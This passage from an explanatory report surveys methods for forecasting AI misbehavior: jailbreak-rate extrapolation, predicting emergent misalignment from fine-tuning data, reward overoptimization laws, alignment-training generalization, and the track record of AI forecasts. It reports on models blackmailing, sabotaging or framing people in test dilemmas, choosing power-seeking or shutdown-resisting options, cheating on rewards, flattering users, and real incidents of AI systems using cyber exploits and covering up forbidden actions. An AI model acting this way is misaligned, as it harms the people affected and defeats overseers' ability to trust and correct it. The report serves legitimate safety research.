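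A developer who tried 1,000 such prompts once each would probably see no failures. The developer could measure the probabilities in the first two rows and use them to predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts would succeed about 12% of the time.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each prompt, then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. In 72% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Those misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability was under 2 percentage points.

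A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of just the ten worst, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

The forecasts were also useful in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another, they varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how likely it was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the advantage was smaller in the cases where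 a developer would most need a forecast, when no instructions in the small sample had made the bad option the more likely one. In those cases, the errors were 14 points and 18 points, respectively.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure how often a model gives a rare answer to a given prompt, using fewer samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference between the two. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1% of the time and the original gives it one time in a million, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a case. The answer would appear about 100 times in 10,000 samples from the unsafe version, which is enough for a good estimate. The original model would need about a million samples to produce it once. This could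 make Jones and colleagues' method more practical, since sampling enough answers to each prompt takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't solve the problem of finding the rare prompts.

### Models with new abilities

None of these results shows that forecasts of misbehavior would stay accurate after a large change in what models can do. Jones and colleagues kept the model and the kind of prompts the same, and extrapolated only to a larger number of prompts, at most 1,000 times as many. Real attackers change their prompts when they learn what a model can do. Williams and colleagues studied successive versions of GPT-5 released over about seven months, and they caution against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes" in what a model can do.

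Forecasts seem to stay fairly accurate when what people ask changes gradually. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a modest loss of accuracy given that the conversations were about two years old. Outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private data, could therefore make rough forecasts from public conversations.

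A large gain in ability makes old conversations less useful for forecasting. Few people ask a chatbot to run a server for a week until one can do it, so old conversations contain few such requests. The simulation also regenerates only one reply at a time, so it could easily miss failures that build up over days of work or spread among many agents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured these failures, so the company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures.

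GPT-6 Astra is a harder test than the GPT-5 series because it is the first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's risk framework. The simulation predicted about half as much serious misbehavior from Astra as from GPT-5.6 Sol in internal coding work. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's internal work with tools, so it should be able to check this forecast against the model's actual behavior.

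## Can behavior be forecast from the training data and method?

Unlike a deployment simulation, a forecast from the training data doesn't need a finished model, so the developer could still change the data. Researchers can now read a small fine-tuning dataset and predict, clearly better than chance, which kinds of misbehavior it will increase. They also have a formula for what happens when training optimizes a model too hard for a flawed reward. It is much harder to predict how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

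### Why the examples don't settle behavior elsewhere

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 conversations in which the assistant praises bad business plans. Many dispositions would produce these answers. The model might flatter people who ask about business, flatter everyone, or not care whether its advice harms people. These fit the examples equally well but lead to very different behavior when someone asks about a medical symptom.

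Bayes's rule shows why more examples of the same kind don't help. For two dispositions A and B and training data D,

P(A | D)/P(B | D) = P(D | A)/P(D | B) × P(A)/P(B)

If A and B predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds after training are the same as the odds before it. If "flatters everyone" was four times as likely as "flatters only business owners" before training, it is still four times as likely after a million such examples. Neural networks don't literally apply Bayes's rule, but something other than the examples has to determine which behavior the model learns, and its earlier training is an obvious candidate.

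Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that earlier training can make forecasts based only on fine-tuning data fail. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec of the kind OpenAI uses. Two models trained on documents about different specs then went through identical alignment fine-tuning and came out with different values. A forecast based only on the fine-tuning data would have been the same for both.

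The cause of a trait can also be hard to find in the data. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model was confused about the date and would commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda traced both traits mostly to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Perhaps the new answers taught the model something that conflicted with the trait, while deletion left the rest of the old teacher's answers in place. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry such traits.

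### Forecasting misalignment from a dataset

Training on data with a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. The term is unrelated to abilities that emerge with scale. *Alignment Forecasting* used ten datasets that each combine one fault with one subject, such as invented statistics in medical answers or advice that flatters business owners, and kept only examples that an AI safety monitor would let through. When GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on one of these datasets, that dataset's fault increased most in the model's answers, but other faults increased too.

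To find out whether anyone could predict this, they fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. The datasets were the ten flawed ones, six with accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy, and 16 from two real collections of training data. Most of those 16 had bad examples mixed in. They then tested the models for 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and resisting shutdown.

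For each kind of misbehavior, a model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and every question had one misaligned option. Misbehavior counted as increased if the model chose the misaligned options significantly more often after fine-tuning than before, and if the increase was larger than the shift that harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model. A forecaster had to give the probability of an increase for each combination of model, dataset and misbehavior. The benchmark has over 5,000 of these forecasting questions.

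The main test used 426 of them, covering the five most capable models and nine datasets. The forecasters were built without access to any of these models or datasets. Misbehavior increased in 95 cases, or 22%.

The researchers ranked forecasters by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which misbehavior increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if a forecaster gives 60% and 30% to two cases with an increase, and 40%, 20% and 10% to three without, the case with the increase has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

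| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier cases | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| A simple formula combining the same four signals | 0.801 |

The four signals are all available before fine-tuning:

- **Base rate:** how often this kind of misbehavior increased in earlier fine-tuning runs.
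- **Coherence:** how consistently the data push toward this misbehavior, as rated by an AI after another AI has searched the dataset and written a report.
- **Breadth:** the highest coherence rating the dataset gets for any of the 16 kinds.
- **Susceptibility:** how often the model chose the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

The formula relied almost entirely on breadth, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misbehavior that increased. So most of its success comes from predicting that a dataset that consistently teaches any one fault will also lead to several others. Susceptibility was a poor predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.410.

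AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it can't show whether the probabilities are accurate. The researchers measured that with the Brier score, which here is the average squared error of the probabilities. The formula scored 0.134, about 23% lower than the 0.173 that would result from giving every case a 22% chance. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than giving every case a 22% chance.

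A developer who used the formula to flag increases would get many false alarms. On a set of cases balanced so that half had an increase, it was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on both halves, then in 100 ordinary cases, 22 of which have an increase, it would catch about 15 of the increases and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 78 cases. That is good enough for choosing which datasets to inspect, but not for rejecting them automatically.

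The 426 cases are also not fully independent, because they come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of one chat collection, UltraChat. The researchers found that the dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehavior, but they calculated the uncertainty as if every case were independent. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the 0.03 they report. Reassuringly, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 when they split the models and datasets randomly in other ways.

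The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and it uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for behavior in open conversation. To compare the two settings, the researchers used their signals to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 UltraChat conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the filtered data showed the least added misalignment, with one tie. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the misbehavior score rose by 0.09 with this filter and by 0.13 with no filter, but the error bars overlapped, so the benefit for real conversations is unclear. One possible reason, suggested by Engels and Nanda's work, is that deleting examples may leave a trait in place even when the forecast for the whole dataset is right.

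### Reading the model's reaction to the data

An alternative is to measure how the data affect the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which represent personality traits as directions in these activations. Starting from a written description of a trait such as flattery, software collects one group of answers that show the trait and another group that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

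v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

Subtracting a multiple of *v* while the model runs suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along *v* helps monitor it.

The same measurement could be used to forecast behavior before training. A developer would run the proposed training answers through the model and compare them with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers averaged 0.9 along the flattery vector and the model's own answers averaged 0.3, training would be likely to make the model more flattering, even if no single answer looked bad to a reader. The developer would still need past training runs to learn how much a gap of 0.6 usually increases flattery.

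Forecasts that summarize the training data through a model's average activations have a weak record so far. *From Data to Behavior* uses this approach, and in one test its forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. Outside auditors usually can't use such methods because they don't have access to the activations of proprietary models. A persona vector also covers only a trait that somebody has thought to describe.

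### A law for flawed rewards

One effect of the training method follows a formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, higher scores eventually stop meaning better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

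Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers for a small reward model's score and used the large one to score the same answers.

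The simplest way to optimize is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, they found that true quality follows

R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the large reward model's score. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

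| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True improvement R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking from about 150 answers would be best here, and picking from 60,000 would be worse than picking from 10.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had seen results only up to *n* = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000. They call this "a true advance prediction" and report that their laws predicted accurately. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different formula:

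R = d(α − β log d)

In this version, α could stay the same for reward models of every size while β changed smoothly with size. This made it possible to predict the best answer quality achievable with a reward model of a given size. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but the quality of its answers peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

The constants changed less regularly with the amount of preference data, and below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the small reward model's own score, which is the number a developer sees during training.

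Later work extended the law but left some of these gaps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. A quadratic curve in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well, so the results support the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, more than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

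The law succeeds partly because it predicts only the average quality of answers for a fixed reward model, after someone has measured α and β. It does not predict what the bad answers will be like. A developer who knew the law before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could have expected that optimizing too hard for thumbs-up ratings would eventually make answers worse, but not that the model would urge people to act on impulse.

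To predict a trait, a forecaster needs to know how training rewards it. Suppose, as a simplification, that cheating attempts earn a reward twice as often as honest ones, and that each round of training doubles the odds of cheating. A model that cheats in 1% of attempts at the start will cheat in 56% after seven rounds, while one that starts at 0.01% will cheat in only 1.3%. Testing each model on 100 attempts before training could easily show no cheating by either.

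Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures during reinforcement learning. Its researchers checked the framework on several training setups. They argue that the debate about why traits become more or less common still relies mainly on qualitative arguments. With measurements of these pressures, forecasters would at least have data to extrapolate from.

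### How far alignment training carries over

Developers also want to know whether training a model to behave well in some situations will improve its behavior in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, mainly with older Claude models. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved:

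| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these explained dilemmas | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

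The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. It looks much less relevant to the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. Most people who read these datasets would probably have expected the first set of dilemmas to work well, since it has thousands of examples of the right behavior in nearly the same situation. The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act).

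The advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. That model almost never committed blackmail on the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

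Some training that looked even less like the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further one, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. This explanation fits the finding that, in one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

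*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports another case in which the effects of training carried over to new settings. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, and tested the methods on benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

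Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

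These observations are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tested particular training methods and found that some carried over to particular tests and others didn't, while Lindsey gives a general judgment about how such efforts usually turn out, without a success rate. The successes came from trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets, and the AI agents repeatedly trained a model for about half an hour and checked its benchmark scores. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why their methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings.

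## How accurate have researchers' own forecasts been?

AI researchers and experienced forecasters have mostly expected models to gain abilities more slowly than they did. The best group forecasts came within a point of the result on some benchmarks and missed others by 20 points. Few people have written down forecasts of how models will behave and checked them, so there are almost none to score.

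### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

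Four of these were about tests of AI. *MATH* is a set of competition problems, QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
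|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these percentages are the probabilities that forecasters gave to results at least this good, good forecasts should average about 50% over many questions, because results should beat expectations about half the time. Both groups averaged less than that, the superforecasters by more. But there were only four questions, and one unexpectedly fast trend could explain all four misses.

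The forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they were not simply cautious about technology. The experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favored these methods. On the AI benchmarks, predicting no change must have been less accurate than any forecast of some progress.

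Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The organizers also checked whether people who forecast well over three years held different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If they did, their views might deserve more weight. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

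A good short-run record therefore did not favor either the worried or the unworried. The test could easily have missed a modest relationship, though, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. Luck shrinks a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill. If it were one quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.15. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so the study would have missed it about half the time.

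### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey about 2025 that went better. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that it was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during that time, so some people answered with newer information than others. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. In this table, the starting scores include o3 where it had set a new record:

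| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
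| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters showed real skill on the first six questions, where their median forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. On public concern, the median forecast's error was about eight times as large as the error from assuming no change. The forecast's near-perfect accuracy on RE-Bench is somewhat doubtful, because the actual score comes from a single model tested on only five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher.

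Some of the mistakes have identifiable causes. On Cybench, several respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that might bring scrutiny, and some didn't extend the existing trend at all. The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure for OpenAI, but correcting it would not have removed the error. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have raised the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

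The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents doubted that models could give novices meaningful help in creating these last threats. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of the median forecasts is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The forecast for a fourth category, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

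The survey's success can't be credited to AI researchers in general, because its respondents were an unusual group. The AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. The success was also that of the median forecast, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's.

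The respondents' long-run views were again only weakly related to their accuracy. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, other experts, superforecasters and the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late 2025 forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

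That miss looks worse than it was because the test was so small. As one reader pointed out, it had only 15 problems at the time, so 33% meant solving five. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. On a test this small, one good result can bring a forecast forward by years.

The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

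Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that experts underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

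Todd's record was mixed. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had older information but did much better, forecasting 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's and looked on track in October.

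Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also assumed that scores rise in a straight line. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can come before large later ones.

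Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but Cotra's forecast for the next year soon looked too low. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

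That was a large revision to base on such an uncertain estimate. A 12-hour time horizon that doubled every 131 days would reach only about 60 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also took into account the large programs that agents had already written. It may never be possible to score the two forecasts accurately, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

A few forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary update had raised their estimate to 75% by July 2026.

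The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI personal assistants would struggle to find many users.

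This grade depends on choices the graders made when scoring their own forecast. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as one version of their forecast predicted, and 66% as fast as the version they originally published, which contained an error. Either way, progress fell between the panel's forecasts and the scenario's on most measures.

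In public predictions, famous people have also tended to expect progress sooner than it came. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Todd's assessment of company leaders is more favorable, finding that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

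### Surveys of researchers and the Riemann hypothesis

The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the estimate in a similar 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050.

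On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A computer had checked every step. The researchers' median forecast was that a proof would take about 30 years, but it took less than two.

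Researchers whose median forecast was 2054 may still have thought 2026 was possible. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would imply a chance of about 4.5% in the first two years. That is a bad forecast, but not as bad as an error of 28 years suggests. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

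Other groups were closer, though they answered different questions:

- The median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Alpöge's proof clearly meets this standard.
- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. But Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the work, so this proof may not count.

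The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the LEAP experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Across all of LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Researchers' long-range forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 machine learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Some estimated the probability of human-level AI within a set number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach a set level. The second wording produced timelines 57% shorter than the first.

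The 2019 survey also included 49 people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Their combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. The forecast date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034 between the two surveys. Nobody can score the dates for human-level AI yet, but answers that shift this much with wording are weak evidence about when it will arrive.

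### Guessing which research idea will work

Researchers might be better at predicting experiments in their own field than the state of AI years ahead. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Each researcher read descriptions of pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and guessed which idea in each pair had done better on most of the benchmarks used to compare them.

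Five researchers on each of five topics judged a total of 45 pairs. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, no better than flipping a coin.

Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but this is not evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues chose the best researchers by their results on the same pairs. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would be right about 69% of the time. The researchers also barely agreed with one another more than chance would produce. Each one matched the majority on 75.1% of pairs, while five coin-flippers would match it on 69%, because each person's own vote is part of the majority.

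Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. This system got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The gap between the system and the majority vote was only seven pairs, so it could be partly luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned models could predict which idea would win as well as or better than frontier models.

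The result for people is also uncertain. With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the majority vote runs from about 34% to 64%, so they may have modest skill. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and papers rarely compare a promising idea with an obviously hopeless one. Researchers may therefore be good at rejecting bad ideas early even if they can't choose between two plausible ones. Still, expertise in a topic gave no large advantage on the choices in this test, and researchers often have to make choices like these.

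### Forecasts of behavior

Scored human forecasts of how a model will behave are very rare. The closest example comes from Owain Evans, whose team first reported emergent misalignment after training models to write insecure code. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Evans described "a little survey" in which the team asked people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans did not say how many people took part or what probabilities they gave.

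Even a large survey of this kind would measure accuracy poorly, because the team chose the question after getting a surprising result. In the main test in *Alignment Forecasting*, a given kind of misbehavior increased in only 22% of cases. Someone who always predicted no increase would have been right 78% of the time but still surprised by the most important results.

Other evidence doesn't show how accurately researchers forecast models' behavior. The AI Digest's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings mainly concerned what models can do rather than how they behave. The OpenAI testers who felt that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off had noticed a real problem, but they gave no probabilities to score.

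We therefore can't conclude that experts forecast behavior less accurately than they forecast ability, though this is plausible because behavior is hard to predict with formulas and simulations. We also can't tell which researchers have the best judgment about behavior. Those who forecast benchmark results well might also forecast behavior well, but nobody has compared the same people's scores on both.

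Such a comparison would not be hard to set up. *Alignment Forecasting* gives the training recipe, the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and a measure of its overall strength with its questions, and a person could use all of these. A test would need about 200 independent yes-or-no questions to reliably distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing, with the questions balanced so that guessing is right half the time. Researchers would have to choose the questions before seeing any results and include the experiments they expect to be dull.

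## Which of these forecasts meet the conditions for trustworthy intuition?

Researchers have scored too few forecasts of behavior to show whose judgment is good. When there is no track record, psychologists assess intuition by asking how the person could have learned to make that kind of judgment. The conditions for learning to predict the loss of small training runs are good. They are mixed for task scores and poor for most questions about how a new model will behave.

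### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was very good. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agreed on most points. They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

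This kind of recognition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs linked to the outcome consistently enough to be useful. The person must also have had a chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

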